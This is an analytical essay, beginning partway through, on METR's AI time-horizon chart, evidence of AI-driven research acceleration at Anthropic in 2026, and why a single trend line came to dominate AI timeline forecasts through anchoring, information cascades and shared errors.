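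A statistician who works with METR had meanwhile built a similar statistical model using Moss's preferred definition. It gave recent leading AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss had found shorter ones. The statistician suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in METR's time estimates for real differences in difficulty, and recalled hearing that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss's claim of a tenfold overstatement is therefore doubtful, but the 80% horizon clearly depends heavily on the statistical model used to calculate it.

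Moss thought the correction would change forecasts by no more than about a year. But in Moss's results, using randomly picked tasks puts the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 80% success 11 months later on the quadratic curve and 20 months later on the steady exponential.

### Does a longer task require more of the same ability?

Anyone who forecasts with these curves assumes that the skills AI gains on hour-long tasks bring it closer to doing year-long ones. Adam Scholl doubts this in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. He suggests first checking whether the idea of a time horizon works for people. Isaac Newton and James Watt were unusually productive, but Scholl can't think of a sense in which their minds had long time horizons. Tasks can also be hard in very different ways. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel, persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war and discovering the laws of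 electromagnetism would all take a long time, but getting better at one needn't help with the others.

Scholl compares forecasts based on METR's tasks to using Stone Age canoeing records to predict when people would reach the moon. He accepts that canoes were bound to come before spacecraft, but knowing when canoes appeared would have helped little in predicting when spacecraft would. He also accepts that a measure can predict something without a clear theory behind it, as Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract pattern puzzles, turned out to do. But he thinks there is only a weak case that time horizons predict transformative AI in this way.

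One commenter replied that a measure of AI ability doesn't have to work for people too. Working memory explains some of the differences in human intelligence, but it might explain almost none of the differences among aliens who all had enormous memories. Task length might be a poor measure of human ability and still be a good measure of AI's. Another commenter argued that long tasks do have something in common, since they require a person to try approaches, learn from the results and keep many smaller plans consistent with one goal. The number of possible sequences of steps multiplies as a task gets longer, so an AI that manages longer tasks must have become better at searching among those sequences. This argument excludes tasks like shoveling a canal, which are long but repetitive.

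These replies make it plausible that planning improves along one continuous scale, but they don't show that planning is all an AI needs for research. Kokotajlo expects the list of missing skills to get shorter as tasks get longer, while Scholl thinks nobody knows what is on the list. If the next missing skill is choosing a good research question, the horizon on well-defined tasks could keep rising without bringing automated research much closer.

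A third commenter thought AI might not need that skill at first. If AI can write code for long stretches, researchers can run many more experiments, which could lead to much stronger AI even if people still choose the experiments. The commenter wrote that this argument fails only if AI is no help in choosing experiments and the experiments use up the available computing power before they have brought much improvement. The commenter found both conditions fairly easy to believe.

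### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Some direct evidence was available by the fall of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report behind the AI Futures Project's latest revision, compares Anthropic's recent progress with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It measures progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The main result, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

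The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that a steady rise on such an index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. If a line on the index becomes 1.9 times as steep, a four-month doubling time shrinks to about two months. METR's time-horizon report of 20 November gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the horizon data don't show such a change. But a single doubling time fitted across several generations of models would largely hide such a recent change, and the Anthropic figures include unreleased models.

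Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Three newer, unreleased models that Anthropic trained between July and October make that reading much harder to defend. The size of the change is still uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

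dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line about 1.6 times as steep also fits the data well. Waiting ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give it time to affect later research, makes the line about 1.7 times as steep. dprkay's best guess was that progress had been about 1.5 times its earlier pace for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice that pace. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would amount to superexponential growth. But dprkay also allows that noise in a few scores could have produced the pattern.

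Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking these alternatives against the full data. METR also read the non-public version of the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This suggests that the hidden evidence is not simply weaker than the published evidence, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgment.

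### What caused the speedup?

METR is confident that this speedup did not come from Anthropic increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other causes were important in late 2025. If AI is the main cause, better models could speed up the development of their successors, and growth might become superexponential. If the cause was a one-time change, growth would remain exponential with a shorter doubling time.

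nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests such a one-time cause. On the public index, the pace of the leading models roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Across the industry, progress is therefore not four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if the frontier had sped up twice. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic's speedup might be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

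This explanation is simple and uses public data. It also fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when other companies are included, and METR's view that AI was not the only cause in late 2025. But AI agents could do far more research work in 2026 than in 2024, so the two speedups may have different causes even if they look alike. Further growth would help to distinguish the causes. If reinforcement learning was the cause, progress should continue along the new, steeper line, whereas a feedback loop should make the line steeper again.

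The evidence from Anthropic's staff is hard to interpret. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Anthropic had also said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him, and coding is only part of research.

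There are non-AI explanations too. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

Computing power for experiments is a further candidate, because METR's finding about training doesn't cover it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, since they can't test their extra ideas without it. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which

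software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs double, the rate of progress doubles. If only labor doubles, the rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the extra labor alone provides less than half of the gain. Tadepalli likewise estimates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50% after accounting for growth in research compute.

One could still credit AI with the whole gain, since in Tadepalli's account the company buys the compute because AI made its researchers more productive. But the distinction between research labor and compute matters for a forecast, because a better model can increase labor quickly, whereas more experiments require chips, electricity and money.

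The same formula suggests that the staff's reports are too high. If research labor became 12 times as productive while compute stayed the same, software progress would be almost four times as fast, about twice the speedup METR estimates for Anthropic's overall progress. Delay may explain part of the difference, since productivity gains take months to show up in a finished model. Software is also only one source of better models, so overall progress would speed up by less than four times.

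### Could the speedup feed itself?

The METR report made Davidson expect the automation of AI research considerably sooner, but in *Updates from METR report* (2026) he warns against equating early automation with an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion also requires progress to keep accelerating after AI has taken over the research, even if the company gets no more computing power.

He divides the feedback loop into three steps. Better models provide more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's report persuaded him that the first step is much stronger than he had thought, since a moderate gain on the index had produced a large gain in useful labor. It changed his view of the second step only a little. Progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled without a shortage of compute holding it back, which counts against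 the view of economists who expected compute to limit progress almost immediately. But he had always thought a shortage was more likely to come later, and the report can't rule that out. Some new algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, in which case discovering them would require more compute, however much labor was available.

The third step depends on what caused the speedup, which is disputed. If reinforcement learning explains part of it, then AI progress was temporarily easier than usual, and Davidson counts this as evidence that research effort now produces more progress. I give this less weight as evidence for the loop than Davidson does, because a method that gives one large gain may not have an equally good successor. The speedup is stronger evidence for a shorter doubling time in the near future than for a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

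### What could slow growth down?

The trend could also slow once companies can no longer scale up reinforcement learning faster than their total training compute. At first they used only a small share of that compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase the amount much faster than the total. A company that raises the share from 1% to 50% increases its reinforcement learning compute fiftyfold, on top of the growth in its total compute. After that it can at most double the share, and any further increase has to come from a larger total.

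*METR Time Horizons* based its prediction of a slowdown on this reasoning. METR's latest doubling time is equivalent to about tenfold growth a year, the same pace as when the post appeared, so the slowdown was not visible by November 2026. But the reasoning still applies, and dprkay thinks the share is already so high that companies may be unable to double it again.

A commenter on Scholl's essay proposed a more general limit. The longest possible horizon might be proportional to some power of the compute used in training, multiplied by a factor for better model designs. In that case, the horizon has grown exponentially because spending on compute has. If compute takes twice as long to double, its contribution to the horizon's growth rate halves. If nobody ever trains a model with more than about 10²⁹ operations, which the commenter considered possible, only better designs could extend the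 horizon beyond that point.

The AI agents that speed up research are also expensive. dprkay infers from OpenAI's published figures that the heaviest-spending tenth of its researchers each used at least $7,500 of AI output a day by mid-August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the company's true cost is a tenth of that, three more doublings would bring it to $6,000 a day, or more than $2 million a year for each of these researchers. More efficient use could delay the point where cost becomes a limit, but dprkay expects a delay of perhaps only a few months.

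METR found no sign that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would significantly slow Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. This is the best available evidence against an early slowdown, but METR was not confident in the finding. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind its final view.

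## Why could one trend line dominate forecasts?

METR's chart probably became influential mostly because it was a good measure and because, for more than a year, forecasters had little else they could extrapolate to a date. It also spread through a small community whose members often know and trust METR's staff, and it fit what many of them already believed. Those social causes helped, but they can't explain why investors adopted the chart too.

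The cause matters because people tend to treat agreement among forecasters as evidence. Their agreement is some evidence if each forecaster compared the chart with the alternatives and judged it best, but much weaker evidence if most of them copied a few others or if they all share whatever errors the chart contains.

### A good measure with few rivals

Kwa and colleagues chose hours of human work as their unit, which almost anyone can understand. Their series runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, a longer span than most benchmarks cover. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Kevin Roose in an article carried by The Indian Express that her team had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line". The time horizons of later models kept growing exponentially, though faster than the 2025 forecast.

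Fithian and Nguyen consider the outside scale the chart's key idea. The Lexile Framework uses a similar scale for reading ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many more benchmarks than METR's suite, but its scores have no meaning outside the index, so a forecaster can't easily say what score an AI would need to replace a researcher. Hours make that choice feel possible, but may also make it feel easier than it is, since two of the *AI 2027* forecasters chose required horizons that differed by a factor of 80.

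Even critics thought forecasters had few alternatives. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked the way people used the chart, but conceded that extending straight lines was "pretty much all we've got". In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam criticized forecasters but similarly excused them because everyone was building models without real-world data. OpenAI released the first such data a year and a half after METR's chart.

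The same community had relied heavily on one imperfect tool before. In 2022 many of its members started from Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates the computing power needed for transformative AI from comparisons with brains and evolution. In the comments on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, one commenter objected that the method would have greatly overestimated the computing power needed for past achievements, such as matching primate vision. A defender agreed that its estimates were orders of magnitude too high, but still called it the best public model by many measures. The AI Futures Project later called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolation, while listing its weaknesses. Using the best available benchmark is reasonable, but it may still be a poor basis for forecasts.

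METR's chart appealed to investors, who had less reason than safety researchers to defer to anyone in Berkeley. This suggests that it would have spread widely even without support from AI safety researchers. According to *Measuring is not enough anymore*, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in January 2026 that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks. Rogé Karma used the chart in *The Atlantic* as evidence that the AI economy was not a bubble. However, investors have their own reasons to like a rising line, and the post suggests that they follow one another.

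### Why people convert other measures into hours

By May 2026, METR's task suite was too easy to measure the best models well. The ECI could still rank them, and Anthropic had its own version, the AECI. Forecasters could have switched to one of these indexes if they had wanted only a good measure of progress, but several people converted the index scores back into METR's hours.

In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI read AECI scores off a graph Anthropic had published. For models that also had a METR result, the consultant fitted a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the time horizon. For time horizons at 50% success, the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation, so the consultant used it to predict the horizons of two newer models.

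| Model | Predicted 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours | at least 16 hours at 50%, 4 hours at 80% |

The prediction for Mythos Preview at 80% success was less than half a doubling too high, a small error compared with METR's own intervals. Nobody could test the prediction at 50%, because the longest task in the suite takes people 30 hours. Press accounts later gave the newer GPT-6 Astra a horizon of a work week on METR's TH2 suite, about the same as the 50% prediction for Mythos Preview. The conversion may therefore overestimate horizons of that length, or the two suites may give different horizons for the same ability.

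Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models comes from a similar conversion. By Naam's rule of five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, a rise of 15 points in a year equals three doublings, or one every four months. Naam criticizes the chart, yet he too converts OpenAI's and Google's results to time horizons to compare them with it. This is good evidence that people value the chart largely for its unit.

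METR's chart and Todd's are only partly independent, though a reader who sees them together might think that two separate measurements agree. The index uses other benchmarks to judge how far one model is ahead of another, but the hours all come from METR. If METR's times for long tasks are twice as long as they should be, the converted horizons are too long as well.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models of their day, so the acceleration of 2024, which appears in both the ECI and the time horizon, could be an artifact of how people measure AI. Because of this possibility, the close fit between the two series can't prove that either one measures general ability correctly.

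### A small and connected community

METR split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. According to Roose, it shares a building in Berkeley with several AI safety groups, and the AI Futures Project is one floor above. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* worked at METR. The people who made the chart and the people who first used it to forecast dates were colleagues or neighbors, so they could easily check each other's work or absorb each other's assumptions.

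*Deference on AI timelines*, a survey from October 2022, comes closest to measuring influence in this community. It asked 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whose views on timelines they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Cotra has since joined METR, and Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project. Someone who still defers to those two may therefore be influenced by METR's trend without studying it.

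The survey can't show that this happens. It took place more than two years before METR published the chart, anyone could answer, and it asked for names but not how much weight respondents gave them. A commenter suspected that some respondents were claiming more independence than they had, because so many said they relied on their own judgment. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since METR's paper, and no study appears to measure directly how much forecasts depend on the chart.

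Witkin blames the chart's success on what its readers already believed. He thinks flawed research can win over even experts if it gives "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative". He notes that no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks the benchmark would have had far less impact if METR had publicized the graph of those results instead. He may well be right about the impact, but models improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, so a forecaster could still have found a steep trend in the messy half, with a lower starting point.

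METR's experiment with programmers is a better test of Witkin's explanation. It came from the same trusted organization and had a stronger design, with random assignment, but it found that AI slowed developers down. Roose writes that AI skeptics seized on it as proof that the revolution in AI coding was mostly hype. Each side had a METR result it liked. But forecasters had another reason to prefer the chart, because they couldn't work out a growth rate, and therefore a date, from a single slowdown in early 2025. Kokotajlo valued the chart highly even though it moved his own date slightly later.

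### Anchoring on METR's numbers

People who estimate an unknown quantity often start from a number they already have and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Although the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, people who saw it stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who saw 65 gave 45%. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

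Another of their experiments is closer to forecasting, because people supplied the anchor themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 512 in the group that saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 in the group that saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman think the students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there, but too little.

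If forecasters anchor on METR's trend, they will probably adjust too little from its published doubling time when new evidence arrives, and their ranges will probably be too narrow. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave ranges they thought were 98% likely to contain the true value, but about 30% of the true values fell outside them. People seem to start from their best estimate and adjust too little in either direction.

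A few cases fit the first prediction. In January 2026 Cotra's forecast for the end of the year was only a little above METR's long-run trend, and GPT-6 Astra passed her forecast by September. The Sequoia investors used a doubling time of about seven months in the same month that METR published estimates of about three and four months for recent years. They concluded that agents would reliably do a full day's expert work by 2028 and a full year's by 2034. That spring, Mythos Preview already had an 80% horizon of four hours, one doubling short of a working day.

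In both cases, the forecast was too slow because it started from the old trend. Anchoring on METR's numbers therefore can't by itself explain short timelines, and in 2026 it may have kept some timelines longer than the evidence justified.

These cases are also weak evidence of a bias. Unlike the random number on the wheel, METR's doubling time is informative, so forecasters should start from it and be careful about moving away. Cotra's forecast could have been sensible and still turned out too low. Nobody has given comparable groups of forecasters different doubling times and compared their dates, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the wheel.

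Many of the forecasters know the research on anchoring. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, an essay in the Sequences, the collection that shaped LessWrong, retells the wheel experiment. Knowing it may not protect them, because Tversky and Kahneman found that experienced researchers make similar errors when they judge intuitively.

### Could the chart have started an information cascade?

Anchoring can happen to someone working alone, but an information cascade requires other people. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible people can end up copying each other even if nobody cares about fitting in.

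In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new crop. Each has a private hint, which is right with probability p, somewhat better than a coin toss. Each also sees what earlier people chose, but not their hints. The first person follows their own hint. The second follows theirs if it agrees with the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both adopt, the third should adopt too, even if their own hint is against it, because two adoptions outweigh one contrary hint. From then on everyone adopts, so their choices no longer reveal their hints.

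The chance that a long line of people ends up making the right choice is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

The table compares this with a majority vote among 51 people who each follow their own hint.

| Accuracy of each hint | Long line of imitators right | Majority of 51 independent people right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 76% |
| 60% | 63% | 93% |
| 75% | 81% | over 99.9% |

If each person has a hint that is right 60% of the time, thousands of people who copy earlier choices are barely more reliable than the first person alone. The best-informed person can make the group less accurate by choosing first, because everyone else may immediately copy them, and the group then learns only what that person knew. Kokotajlo endorsed METR's chart within weeks of its publication, and a newcomer who saw him and other respected forecasters use it might have set aside their own doubts.

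The cascade model only partly fits this community. People on LessWrong can read each other's reasons, and METR published its data and code. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that when people can see the evidence earlier people had as well as what they chose, enough contrary evidence will eventually change what they do. They also cite a 1991 result that people who can choose any value on a continuous scale generally converge on the right one. A forecast date is such a value, since others can infer something about what a forecaster knows from even a small shift, such as from 2030 to 2029. A cascade is therefore more plausible for the yes-or-no choice of whether to use METR's chart than for the date itself.

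It is also more plausible that one trend line could dominate when people pass on conclusions without reasons. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* warned in 2022 that people were saying things like "median 2040" without explaining where the number came from. Its author suspected that everyone was treating other people's timelines as independent, when all of them might go back to the same ten or so people. A screenshot of METR's chart on social media comes with about as little explanation.

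Anchored forecasters respond too slowly to new evidence, but new evidence can break a cascade suddenly, because the cascade rests on what only a few early people knew, however many have joined since. In the cascade model, one public hint can be enough to make people consult their own information again. If hints are right 75% of the time, an average of ten public hints per thousand people raises the chance of ending up with the right choice from 81% to 98%.

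### What agreement is worth

Forecasters can make the same mistake without copying anyone, simply because they use the same data. Suppose each forecast contains an error that all forecasters share, with variance S, and a private error, with variance E. Averaging n forecasts reduces the private errors, but leaves the shared one untouched:

variance of the average = S + E/n

Suppose the shared and private errors each have a standard deviation of two years, so their variances, S and E, are both 4. A single forecast is typically off by about 2.8 years, the square root of 8. The average of 50 forecasts has a variance of 4.08, so it is typically off by about 2.0 years. If the same total error were entirely private, the average would be off by about 0.4 years. With the shared error, the average of 50 forecasts is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

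An outsider can't detect the shared error by comparing the forecasts, because the error moves all of them together. The 50 dates would differ from one another by about two years. Someone who assumed the forecasts were independent would divide that by the square root of 50 and conclude that the average was accurate to within about 0.3 years, which is seven times too precise.

The gap between METR's tasks and real work can lead forecasters to make the same error. Forecasters who treat METR's hours as hours of an OpenAI researcher's work will all expect a given milestone too early, by about the same amount.

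The wide spread of the *AI 2027* forecasters' dates suggests that the shared part of the error may be smaller than in the example. But even a modest shared error makes agreement among forecasters weaker evidence. If the shared error is one year and each forecaster's total error stays the same, the average of 50 forecasts is off by about 1.1 years, nearly three times as much as if the errors were independent.

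People can also count the same evidence more than once. In November 2026 the writer Richard Hanania quoted a critic who argued that METR's chart, the ECI and RE-Bench all show exponential growth and so suggest very short timelines. But some of the tasks in METR's suite come from RE-Bench, and the ECI closely tracks METR's horizons, so the three are far from independent. Tversky and Kahneman found that such overlap makes people more confident. For example, people are more confident predicting the final grades of a student with only B's than those of a student with a mix of A's and C's, although evidence is often consistent only because it overlaps.

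### Forecasts that do not follow the line

Many forecasters have not used METR's trend to date AGI. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey reported in June 2026, the median expert forecast was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. In July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. By comparison, the trend would reach a one-month horizon in the spring of 2027, based on METR's latest figures.

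These forecasts don't necessarily contradict the trend. The institute's definition requires AI to beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An expert could accept METR's whole trend for programming and still expect the other occupations to take decades. Even so, the gap between 2027 and 2050 shows that the chart mainly dominates forecasts about software and AI research, and forecasts by people who think progress there will quickly lead to everything else.

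The chart's strongest supporters have also come to rely on it less. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added coding uplift and revenue as starting points, and in November most of its calculations didn't use the time-horizon trend. This would make sense if forecasters had relied on the chart because they lacked alternatives. But by then METR's old suite could no longer measure the best models, which also made the chart less useful, and the timing doesn't show which reason mattered more.

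### The alarm of November 2026

In November 2026 several prominent people in AI safety became much more alarmed. Mother Jones reports that Kokotajlo wrote that he now expected an intelligence explosion in 2027 and was "scared, sad, and angry". Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones notes that his timetable was an outlier even in this community. Cotra said some evidence, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

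Mother Jones names METR's 5 November report on Anthropic as the most influential new evidence. That report relied mainly on AECI scores, internal data and interviews, and METR did not publish its new horizon values until 20 November, so no new time horizon caused this shift in timelines. A large shift therefore no longer required the time-horizon chart, although it still required evidence from METR.

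The reaction supports the social explanation more strongly than the spread of the original chart did. All three people Mother Jones quotes were among those forum users named most often in the 2022 survey. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers could see METR's conclusions but much less of the basis for them, a situation close to the cascade model.

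Zvi Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people found the report surprising. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If the information was already public, the people who changed their views in November may have been waiting for a source they trusted. That is partly reasonable, because an outside investigator's finding is more credible than a company's claim about itself, and METR also had evidence that outsiders lacked.

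Contrary evidence soon followed. OpenAI's report of 18 November contained richer public data and found that its models were improving only slightly faster than before, on a measure similar to METR's. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Evidence like this could quickly reverse the alarm if it was a cascade, but should change forecasts less if people had good private reasons for it.

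The new forecasts also share a weakness, because they rely on data about one company, Anthropic. Todd extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027, which he described as consistent with other methods. The AI Futures Project also extended Anthropic's figures, and it adjusted its model to METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup. An error in Anthropic's data would now shift several of these dates together, as an error in METR's task times would have done a year earlier.
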